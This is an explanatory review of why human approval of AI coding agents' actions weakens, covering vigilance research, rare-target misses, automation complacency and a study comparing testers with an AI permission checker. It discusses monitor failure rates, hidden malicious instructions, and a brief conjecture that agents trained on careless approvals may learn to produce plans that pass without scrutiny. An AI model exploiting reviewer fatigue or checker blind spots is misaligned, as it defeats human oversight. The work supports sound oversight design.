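# Automated enforcement of AI controls versus manual review: why human oversight weakens and how to design for it

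## What human review and enforced controls are, and the argument between them

A coding agent is an AI program that does software work by running commands on its user's computer. It edits files, installs packages, starts and stops processes, and sends code to other machines. Most of these commands are harmless, but a few could wipe a database or publish a password. Agents have therefore usually asked first through a permission prompt, which shows one action and waits for the user to approve or reject it. A developer might reach the 200th prompt of the day after 199 that were fine, while thinking about a bug. The command is a long line of shell code, and approving it takes one keystroke.

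According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), each developer faces "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions per day. After many requests, people approve with less and less scrutiny, which is usually called approval fatigue. Users who tire of the prompts can switch them off, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations. In August 2026, the company moved most approvals from users to a permission checker, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions, and made this the default for individual and team subscribers.

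Many rules for AI systems, in company policy and in law, work like the prompt. They rely on a person to check what the system produces, and they assume that this person will keep checking. Engineers and psychologists were asking whether people do keep checking, and what software should do if they don't, long before coding agents existed.

### Where the person stands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight works, on this account, if harms become rarer or milder. The definition covers both an engineer who retrains a model after months of drifting accuracy and a compliance officer who orders the retraining. Human review is narrower, in that a person inspects an AI system's output or proposed action and can reject it.

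Human review can happen before, during or after an action, and inattention has different consequences in each case. A permission prompt makes the action wait, so a developer who goes to lunch only delays the work. In live supervision, the system acts while a person watches and can step in, as the safety driver of a self-driving car does. If that person stops paying attention, the system's actions go unchecked. Review afterwards relies on logs, audits and complaints. It cannot prevent the harm under review, but it may reverse it, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent transfer, or prevent similar harm later. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the common labels for these positions: a human in the loop, on the loop and after the loop.

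Permission prompts also require a different kind of attention from live supervision. Classic vigilance experiments used brief signals that an observer could miss by looking away for a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes these from screening tasks, in which a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt is more like screening, since a developer who approves a disastrous command has it in plain view. Findings about missed brief signals may therefore not apply to prompts.

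An enforced control is a limit that software applies to every action, whether or not a person is paying attention. The clearest example is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. An agent inside a sandbox without network access cannot upload a password, whatever its user approves. A permission checker also covers every action, but it relies on a model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. In the test that Anthropic published with its change of default, the checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison drew attention to the 11% it let through.

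Manheim and Homewood define control as operational measures that act before or during a system's operation, and oversight as governance or review after the fact. A person who approves each action can be a form of control, so the distinction is not the same as the one between machines and people. Manheim and Homewood also say that for programmed limits to suffice with nobody watching, the designer has to formalise every relevant system and every scenario in which the limits must apply. Engineers do this routinely for a fuel injection pump, but nobody has done it for an agent with access to a general-purpose command line. A sandbox partly avoids the difficulty, because its designer only has to specify what the agent can reach and need not foresee everything it might do wrong there. The sandbox does need upkeep, since each new capability requires its own configuration.

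### The argument as premises

The case for moving work from reviewers to machines rests on factual claims, any of which could turn out false.

1. Reviewers catch less as time passes. One can plant bad cases early and late in a session and compare.
2. Reviewers catch less as the system becomes more reliable. One can give similar reviewers the same task and vary how often something is wrong.
3. The volume of actions outgrows the attention available. This is partly arithmetic: at half a minute each, two hundred prompts take an hour and forty minutes.
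4. A machine-applied control does not tire. Its rate of blocking bad actions should be the same late in a session as at the start.
5. Therefore such a control should replace human review, or at least come before it.

Anthropic, which sells both the agent and the checker, reports results consistent with this. Paid testers stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The volume claim does not depend on fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes plans, tool choices, reasoning and exchanges between components arriving faster than even a fresh and willing reviewer could meaningfully read them.

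The four premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, however. An automated control does not get tired, but it can still be consistently wrong, as when a sandbox is badly configured. To replace a reviewer, the control has to stop more of what matters than the reviewer does, without blocking so much legitimate work that users turn it off. Whether it does so depends on the particular control and the kind of harm, so general facts about human attention cannot settle the question.

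### Minutes, weeks and years

Most of these worries appear in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about the control rooms of process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate what they can, then leave the operators to do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate and to monitor the rest. Her argument describes three kinds of decline, which happen at very different speeds.

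The fastest takes minutes. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Psychologists call it the vigilance decrement when people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic watching. The developer with two hundred prompts is in a somewhat different position, because the prompts keep coming and each demands a response. But Bainbridge also had doubts about forced activity. Plants had operators write a log to keep them attentive, and she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

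Trust in automation grows over weeks, and according to Bainbridge, operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its risks call for because it usually works. (Automation bias is a related failing, in which a person follows a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong.) Rest does not reduce complacency, which can show up in a user's settings. Anthropic found that the share of active command-line users who had written their own standing approvals for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these approvals are sensible, since nobody needs to approve every directory listing. But a standing approval removes the review completely, while fatigue only weakens it.

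Overseers can lose their skills gradually over years of monitoring. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced, yet must take over just when the process is behaving abnormally. The automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, applies the point to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the ability to sense a strategic omission. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also conjecture that if developers train agents on users' approvals,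 careless approvals may teach the agents to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

The evidence is thinner for effects that take longer to appear. Researchers can measure an hour of prompts in an afternoon, but so far they have mostly inferred the loss of skill among people who oversee AI agents from older automation and early studies of AI users. The remedies also differ. A break may restore attention, but it will not restore the ability to draft a contract. For that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the AI.

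### Catching less while seeing as well as before

If an agent proposes 1,000 commands and 10 are dangerous, the prevalence of bad cases is 1%. The catch rate is the share of those 10 that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets through. The false-block rate is the share of the 990 harmless commands that the reviewer stops. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the commands, and one who never reads them would approve 100%. An approval rate like the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code therefore doesn't show whether reviewers check commands carefully or approve them by reflex, unless we know how many of the commands were bad.

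Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of a low catch rate, low sensitivity and a high criterion. Each command gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and the reviewer rejects the command when that impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell bad commands from good ones by these impressions. The criterion is the threshold, or how much evidence of danger the reviewer needs before rejecting a command.

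Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the impressions from harmless items average 0 and those from bad items average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the observer catches 93% of bad items and wrongly stops 31% of good ones. Now let the same observer, with the same eyes, raise the threshold to 2.5. Applied to the 1,000 commands, the expected results are these:

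| Threshold | Dangerous commands stopped (of 10) | Harmless commands stopped (of 990) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 305 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 6 | 2.0 |

The catch rate has dropped from 93% to 31%, although the observer tells good from bad exactly as well as before. If H is the catch rate, F is the false-block rate, and z is the function that turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations, then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). This gives 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 in the first row and −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2 in the second. The standard measure of the criterion, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, moves from −0.5 to +1.5, where a higher value means more reluctance to report. That reluctance is reasonable, because at the lower threshold a developer interrupts harmless work 305 times to make nine catches.

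Rarity alone pushes people in this direction. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from visual search experiments. When targets were rare, the criterion moved about 1.8 standard deviations towards "nothing there", while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the true effect is probably smaller. Time on the job can have a similar effect. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when factory inspectors detect less as their shift goes on, the cause is usually a change in criterion, and that some remedies exist which would fail if the cause were a loss of sensitivity.

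*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this scheme to the oversight of AI, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signals. Under the scheme, a catch rate alone cannot explain a fall from 17% to 5%, which could mean that testers had stopped reading the commands, or that they read them but had come to expect nothing wrong. Telling these apart would also require the share of harmless commands that the same people refused at the same points in the session. Even then, d′ measures sensitivity alone only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and a prompt records only yes-or-no decisions, which cannot be used to test that assumption.

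### What people supply that a rule cannot

The main reply to the argument accepts most of the evidence about tired reviewers but rejects the conclusion. Agents are useful because they handle tasks that nobody spelled out step by step. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. Bainbridge made a similar point about operating procedures, which cannot cover every possibility, so plants rely on the operator to fill the gaps. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises privacy in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a welfare claimant whose income records conflict or whose hardship is undocumented. Such a case fits no predefined criterion, so someone has to use judgement.

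People can also be held accountable for a decision and hear appeals against it. Manheim and Homewood observe that governance and law sometimes require human accountability as well as human involvement, and they list appeal to a human reviewer as one way to correct a wrong automated decision. So Mitchell and colleagues would keep reviewers but change the job by giving them fewer and better-chosen interruptions, related actions grouped for a single decision, enforced breaks, and practice without the AI. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

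This argument supports keeping people involved, but it only rather weakly supports asking them to approve a two-hundredth prompt. Appeals and accountability come after a decision, and neither requires anyone to approve one shell command after another. Human judgement has to come before the action when the harm is irreversible, but reviewers need information, time and real authority to exercise it. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these, oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no power to prevent it.

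Much of the remaining disagreement is about who picks the cases that a person reviews. If software settles the routine cases and escalates the rest to a person, the reviewer sees fewer cases and a larger share of bad ones, which should make the reviewer readier to object, according to the evidence about prevalence. This works only if the software can tell which cases are unusual. The EDPS lists this among the mistaken assumptions about automated decisions, noting that a system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for requesting help. No person reviews a dangerous action that the software classifies as routine. Bainbridge had already asked who notices when the alarm system itself is not working properly, and she doubted that an operator who had watched it work for years would.

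## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events and supervising automation

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines, and how long their shifts should last. His experiments, published in 1948, were the first major laboratory evidence that people miss more targets the longer they watch. Researchers have since varied how rare the targets are, and have had people supervise automation that does most of the watching.

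### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of the steps. A skip was easy to see for anyone who was looking, but it lasted only a moment.

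Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. After the first half-hour they missed far more skips, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the watch. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, place the steep drop within the first half-hour, with a slower decline afterwards. In both accounts most of the loss comes early, so cutting a two-hour watch to one hour would prevent little of it. The half-hour break, however, fully restored performance. This pattern of decline is an average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual watchers rarely follow it closely.

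It is less clear from Mackworth's experiments whether urging people to pay attention helps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field's first 75 years, report that urging had no effect, while feedback on performance or a striking interruption such as a telephone call reduced or removed the decline. But by Shalev's account, the telephone message was itself an appeal to try harder, given after an hour, and detections then rose sharply. The experiment therefore can't show whether the interruption or the encouragement caused the improvement.

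Mackworth also tried warning participants in advance. He told them to be on high alert and expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft shown on a second display would supposedly enter a danger zone. The warning made no difference. Reminding a company's reviewers at the start of the day how much depends on them is much more like this warning than like the telephone call.

### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

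A watcher who reports fewer skips may have lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them, or stopped looking for part of the time. Psychologists have argued over these explanations since 1963, when two experiments applied signal detection theory to the problem and produced conflicting results.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from non-signals, held steady. J. F. Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate point out that Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less often. They also note the irony that detections did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's study.

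In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed a rule under which both sides could be right. He argued that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. For example, listeners must remember the usual tone to judge whether a new one is slightly louder, but they don't need that memory to detect a tone in a burst of noise. Parasuraman tested both tasks at 15 and 30 events a minute. Sensitivity fell only in the loudness task at the faster rate, but in all four conditions people became less likely to report a target over time, whether or not one was present.

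A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues only partly supported the rule. It pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, with an average loss of about 0.7 on a standardised scale. Sensitivity also fell in slow tasks and in tasks that made no demand on memory.

Many of those measurements, however, cannot distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that a loss of sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. But in most vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so a stricter criterion has no room to lower the false-alarm rate.

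Thomson and colleagues designed an experiment to get around this problem. Participants watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity appeared to fall when calculated over all the words, but when the researchers compared targets with just the lures, only the criterion had changed. Klein and Feltmate accept the point about measurement but think Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the older literature.

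Lapses also distort both measures at once. The observer in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of −0.5, and so catches 93% of dangerous commands and wrongly stops 31% of harmless ones. If this observer approves a quarter of all commands without looking and judges the rest as before, the catch rate falls to 70% and the false-block rate to 23%. The same formulas now give a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of about 0.1. The observer appears less able to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones and more reluctant to block commands, even though their judgment of the commands they look at has not changed.

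Newer studies try to separate the three by plotting detections against signal strength. Lapses lower the top of this curve, because a person who isn't looking misses even a glaring target. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and a loss of sensitivity makes it shallower. McCarley and Yamani at first found all three changes using this method. Other researchers then applied it to a large existing dataset and found evidence of lapses rather than lost sensitivity. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a further study by McCarley and colleagues that, according to its title, found changes in bias, lapse rate and guess rate, "but not sensitivity".

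A stricter criterion is the best-supported part of the vigilance decrement, and the case for lapses has grown. The case for lost sensitivity is weaker than it looked in 1995, though Klein and Feltmate think rejecting it for all tasks is unwarranted.

How to help a tired reviewer depends on why their performance has fallen. If sensitivity has fallen, the reviewer needs rest, a slower pace or a clearer display, and pressure to reject more would mainly stop more harmless actions. If the criterion has drifted, the reviewer can still tell good cases from bad ones, and the remedy is to change how many bad cases they expect or how serious a miss seems. Neither approach does much about lapses, in which the reviewer approves without looking. Those require an interruption, or a system that detects when nobody has read the request.

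### Why attention fades

The traditional explanation, the resource account, holds that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental supply that only rest restores. In support of this, people find vigilance tasks stressful and tiring, and performance tends to fall faster when the task is harder. The mind-wandering account instead holds that such tasks are dull, so attention drifts to other thoughts. *Resource-control theory* combines the two by supposing that the total supply stays constant while the ability to keep it on the task weakens. The *opportunity-cost* version holds that the mind keeps weighing the task against more rewarding things to think about.

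Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the resource account in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. They had 595 students watch characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. The nine-minute task had five blocks, with ten-second pauses between them. During each pause, about half the students saw their accuracy for the previous block, and the others saw only a countdown.

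Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same pauses, so rest cannot explain the difference, and a percentage on a screen should not be able to restore a depleted resource. This is rather good evidence against simple depletion, at least over nine minutes, but weaker evidence about the second hour of a watch. Robison and colleagues also list several published experiments in which feedback did not help, and others in which even false feedback did. If false feedback helps, feedback must work partly by keeping people engaged, not only by telling them what they got wrong.

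Some of the decline may come from people responding more slowly rather than missing more targets. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,200 pairs of coloured letters over 40 minutes, of which 40 were targets. One group could identify targets by comparing the two letters, while the other had to remember which combination counted. The memory group's performance declined more steeply only when the analysis counted late responses as misses. Eye tracking showed growing delays between looking at the second letter and responding. Such delays are dangerous when a safety driver has to react, but nearly harmless when someone is answering a permission prompt.

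According to the expectancy account, people begin a watch expecting more targets than there are. They report targets too readily at first, then adopt a stricter criterion as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this as a major cause of the shift. Training could make the shift larger. In the experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues, a quarter of the practice trials were targets, compared with about 3% in the main task, and on this account that difference alone could produce some decline. A security course that shows reviewers one attack after another might have the same effect.

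These accounts don't exclude each other. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single account covers all the findings, as do Lupiáñez and colleagues. For someone designing a review process, the important disagreement is whether reviewers can't keep paying attention or no longer find it worthwhile, because only an inability to pay attention would make a decline in performance unavoidable without rest.

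### Rare targets in plain view

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been on the job long. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which used an artificial version of airport baggage screening, misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rare. Other researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards, moving displays, mammograms and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience does not remove the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which trained radiologists and US airport screeners also missed more when targets were rare.

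Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from players who searched for 78 illegal items. Players found the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time on only 27% of their appearances, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for about 92% of the variation. If 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, that 1% includes different kinds of command, such as those that delete backups, leak passwords or tamper with packages, and a reviewer may almost never see any one kind.

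One possible reason people miss something that stays in front of them is that they stop searching too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of radiologists' misses occurred because the radiologist never looked at the area around the cancer. When nearly all images contain nothing to find, a quick look is nearly always enough, so people learn to look quickly.

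Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suggested that many observers who missed a rare target had seen it but had already pressed the usual "no target" key. When observers could correct their last response, most of the misses disappeared. If so, an undo button would solve much of the problem. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says only that hasty responses explain the higher miss rate for rare targets "in some circumstances", and in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, forcing observers to wait before answering did not eliminate it.

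Taylor and colleagues did eliminate the effect by asking observers to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. Observers frequently picked the real target. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, asking observers whether the item they had picked really was a target, and the misses returned. These observers had found the right item but decided it was not a target, as people with a strict criterion would.

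Observers' criterion may not fully explain why they miss rare targets. When Becker and colleagues planted extra known targets among the ordinary displays, observers found more of the real ones without raising more false alarms. A looser criterion would have increased false alarms too. In their eye-tracking experiment, the planted targets seemed to steer observers' eyes towards items with similar features, and observers mainly got better at finding targets that matched the planted ones.

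Most other attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Recording people on video improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged. Live feedback about which parts of the display they hadn't looked at did not make observers search more thoroughly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets. The burst also increased false alarms.

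The prevalence effect is in some ways more troubling for human review than the vigilance decrement, because it affects even fresh reviewers and a break doesn't make bad cases more common. It also means that when a developer makes an AI agent safer, the agent's remaining dangerous actions become harder for a person to catch.

### Supervising automation that usually works

Someone who supervises automation usually has other work to do, and the automation catches most of the problems, whereas the observer in a visual search experiment does all the looking. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how supervising automation affects detection. Forty people took part in two experiments, and each flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task they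 steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions.

For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

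An earlier report on the same design, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the task. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, spread over four gauges. If the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. With high reliability, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions and left two for the participant; with low reliability, it caught nine and left seven.

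Twenty-four people took part in this version. Those with varying automation caught more than 80% of its failures after the fourth block, while those with constant automation still caught few. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant group improved but never matched the varying group.

Within the constant group in the 1992 results, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions and those whose automation caught 56.25%. Performance suffered when reliability was unchanging, whatever its level. These results fit poorly with the claim that reliable automation makes its supervisors careless, which people often cite these experiments to prove. Each condition had so few people that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and 87.5%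 is far below the reliability of most automation that anyone would trust. Still, the prevalence experiments give better support than this one to the premise that reviewers catch less as a system becomes more reliable.

The word "complacency" may also be misleading here. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but added that the automation was not completely reliable. Participants who then checked the gauges only occasionally were partly following instructions. Calling them complacent requires a standard for how often a sensible person would have checked, given the other tasks. Judging a developer who skims permission prompts while working on a bug requires a similar standard.

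Safety depends on the combined performance of person and machine. The varying automation caught about 72% of malfunctions on average. If a person catches 80% of the remainder, the pair catches about 94%. With automation that always catches 87.5%, the person would have to catch 55% of the remainder to match that. Parasuraman and colleagues found that combined performance was better with varying automation than with constant automation, especially after the automation had failed completely. Worse monitoring by the person can therefore offset part of an improvement in the automation, though that is no reason to make a safety system less reliable on purpose.

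Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing malfunctions when they monitored by hand. More of them noticed it when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The same decline appeared in a simple vigilance task, but people who had only the flight simulator's gauges to watch did equally well early and late. The other work seems to have been necessary for the decline in the simulator, though evidently not in the simpler and duller task.

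### Crews, training and practice

A second person is an obvious safeguard, and aviation has long relied on one. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They counted *omission errors*, in which a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the aid's instruction although other instruments contradict it. The crews made both kinds of error as often as the individuals did.

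A second reviewer helps only if the two people miss different things. If each independently misses 30% of bad actions, 9% get past both, but the figure stays near 30% if both skip the same check because the same machine reported no problems. Becker and colleagues cite one visual search study in which adding a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

Skitka and colleagues also tried training people about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that people who have learned to distrust advice can check it when it arrives, but in an omission error no advice arrives to prompt a check. For human review of an AI agent, this suggests that warning reviewers about automation bias may help them question the actions they see, but is less likely to help them notice problems that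 no prompt mentions.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) is a review of research on complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. The training result from Skitka and colleagues is compatible with this, since training only reduced one kind of error. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the two problems overlap and attention is central to both. A person who accepts wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked without taking it in.

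If attention is the common cause, choosing more careful reviewers is unlikely to solve the problem, because a careful reviewer with three other jobs may do worse than an ordinary one with nothing else to do.

### From gauges and letters to real review

The tasks in these experiments differ a good deal from each other, and more from the work of a professional reviewer.

| Experiment | What people watched | Pace | How often a target came |
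|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth | A moving pointer | One step a second | 1% of steps |
| Robison and colleagues | Flashing characters | About one a second | 17% of characters |
| Gartenberg and colleagues | Pairs of letters | One pair every two seconds | 3% of pairs |
| Becker and colleagues, without planted targets | A T among Ls | Set by the observer | 10% of displays |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Four gauges, alongside other tasks | Continuous | Two or seven missed malfunctions in ten minutes |

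The percentage in each row depends on that row's conditions. Sensitivity tends to fall more when events come faster, although See and colleagues found that this varied with the type of task. Extra tasks impaired monitoring in the flight simulator, but having too little to do can also impair it. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under both low and high mental load but not under moderate load. Other researchers have not always reproduced this pattern. People also do better when they control the pace, as someone answering permission prompts normally does.

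The psychologist Peter Hancock objects more broadly that experimenters create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to monitor something they have no reason to care about. Many participants are students working for course credit, and a missed letter harms nobody. Hemmerich and colleagues concede that laboratory tasks need to be more realistic, but reply that similar declines occur in surveillance, military monitoring and among drivers of automated cars, where the stakes are real.

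Hancock's view gets some support from a study, cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, in which people inspecting mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the higher stakes may be the reason. The pace may also have helped, since people who read mammograms ordinarily set their own. Even with steady sensitivity, a reader's criterion can drift, and the prevalence experiments suggest that it would in readers who find three or four cancers in every thousand women they screen.

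## Experiments in which people approve the actions of AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers had people approve an AI agent's actions, check its finished work or watch it use websites. These tasks are closer to real review, such as judging a line of shell code, than watching a clock hand or a row of gauges is. Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026 to support its change of default.

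### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study using its agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

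The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The company's permission checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the checker allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
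| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might run a command only if both the checker and the person allow it. On these figures, the two would together stop 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The person would add six catches but would still have to answer every prompt.

Testers missed most dangerous commands, and they did even worse on the 116 that the checker also missed, refusing only six. If they had refused these at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. They refused 5% of the dangerous commands that the checker allowed and 15% of those it blocked, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous, for people and software alike. The two-person crews in the automation experiments had a similar problem.

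Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can work out their sensitivity. Someone who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have scored as well as the testers did, although Claude Code's real users reject far fewer.

### Fatigue or different people

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the rates of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts come from different people. The drop resembles the decline that critics of human review predict, but it compares different testers rather than following the same ones over a session.

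The testers in the late group may have differed from the others from the start. Only those who answered at least 50 prompts could be in that group, and people who approve without reading answer more prompts in an hour. This could produce Anthropic's two figures, 17% early in a session and 5% later, without any fatigue. For example, if half the testers are careful and always refuse 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and always refuse 5%, the average is 17% when both kinds are present. If only the hasty testers get past 50 prompts, the average from then on is 5%.

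This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because laboratory studies often find a decline within the same people. But the published figures cannot separate the two explanations, and Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group. An experiment could separate them by showing each tester several dangerous commands, or by giving everyone the same number of prompts and choosing at random when the dangerous one appears.

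Even if fatigue caused all of the drop, it would be the smaller part of the problem. Early in their sessions, testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so their catch rate started 72 percentage points below the checker's. It fell another 12 points over a long session. Breaks and shorter sessions could at best keep people catching about 17% of the dangerous commands.

Some of that poor start may be because the code was not the testers' own and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Developers at work have more to lose, but they also have more deadlines, and people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual. It also matters how many testers could read shell commands fluently. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

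Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it has not published the list of commands. Willison still accepts that the checker is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

### Approving a day of errands

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, counted how often people refused legitimate actions as well as bad ones. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

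Thirty-four people approved or denied every action. They blocked 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. Blocking 60% is far better than 13.6%, but the task was also much easier. More than a third of the actions were overreach, the study took about 11 minutes, and each prompt described the action in plain language.

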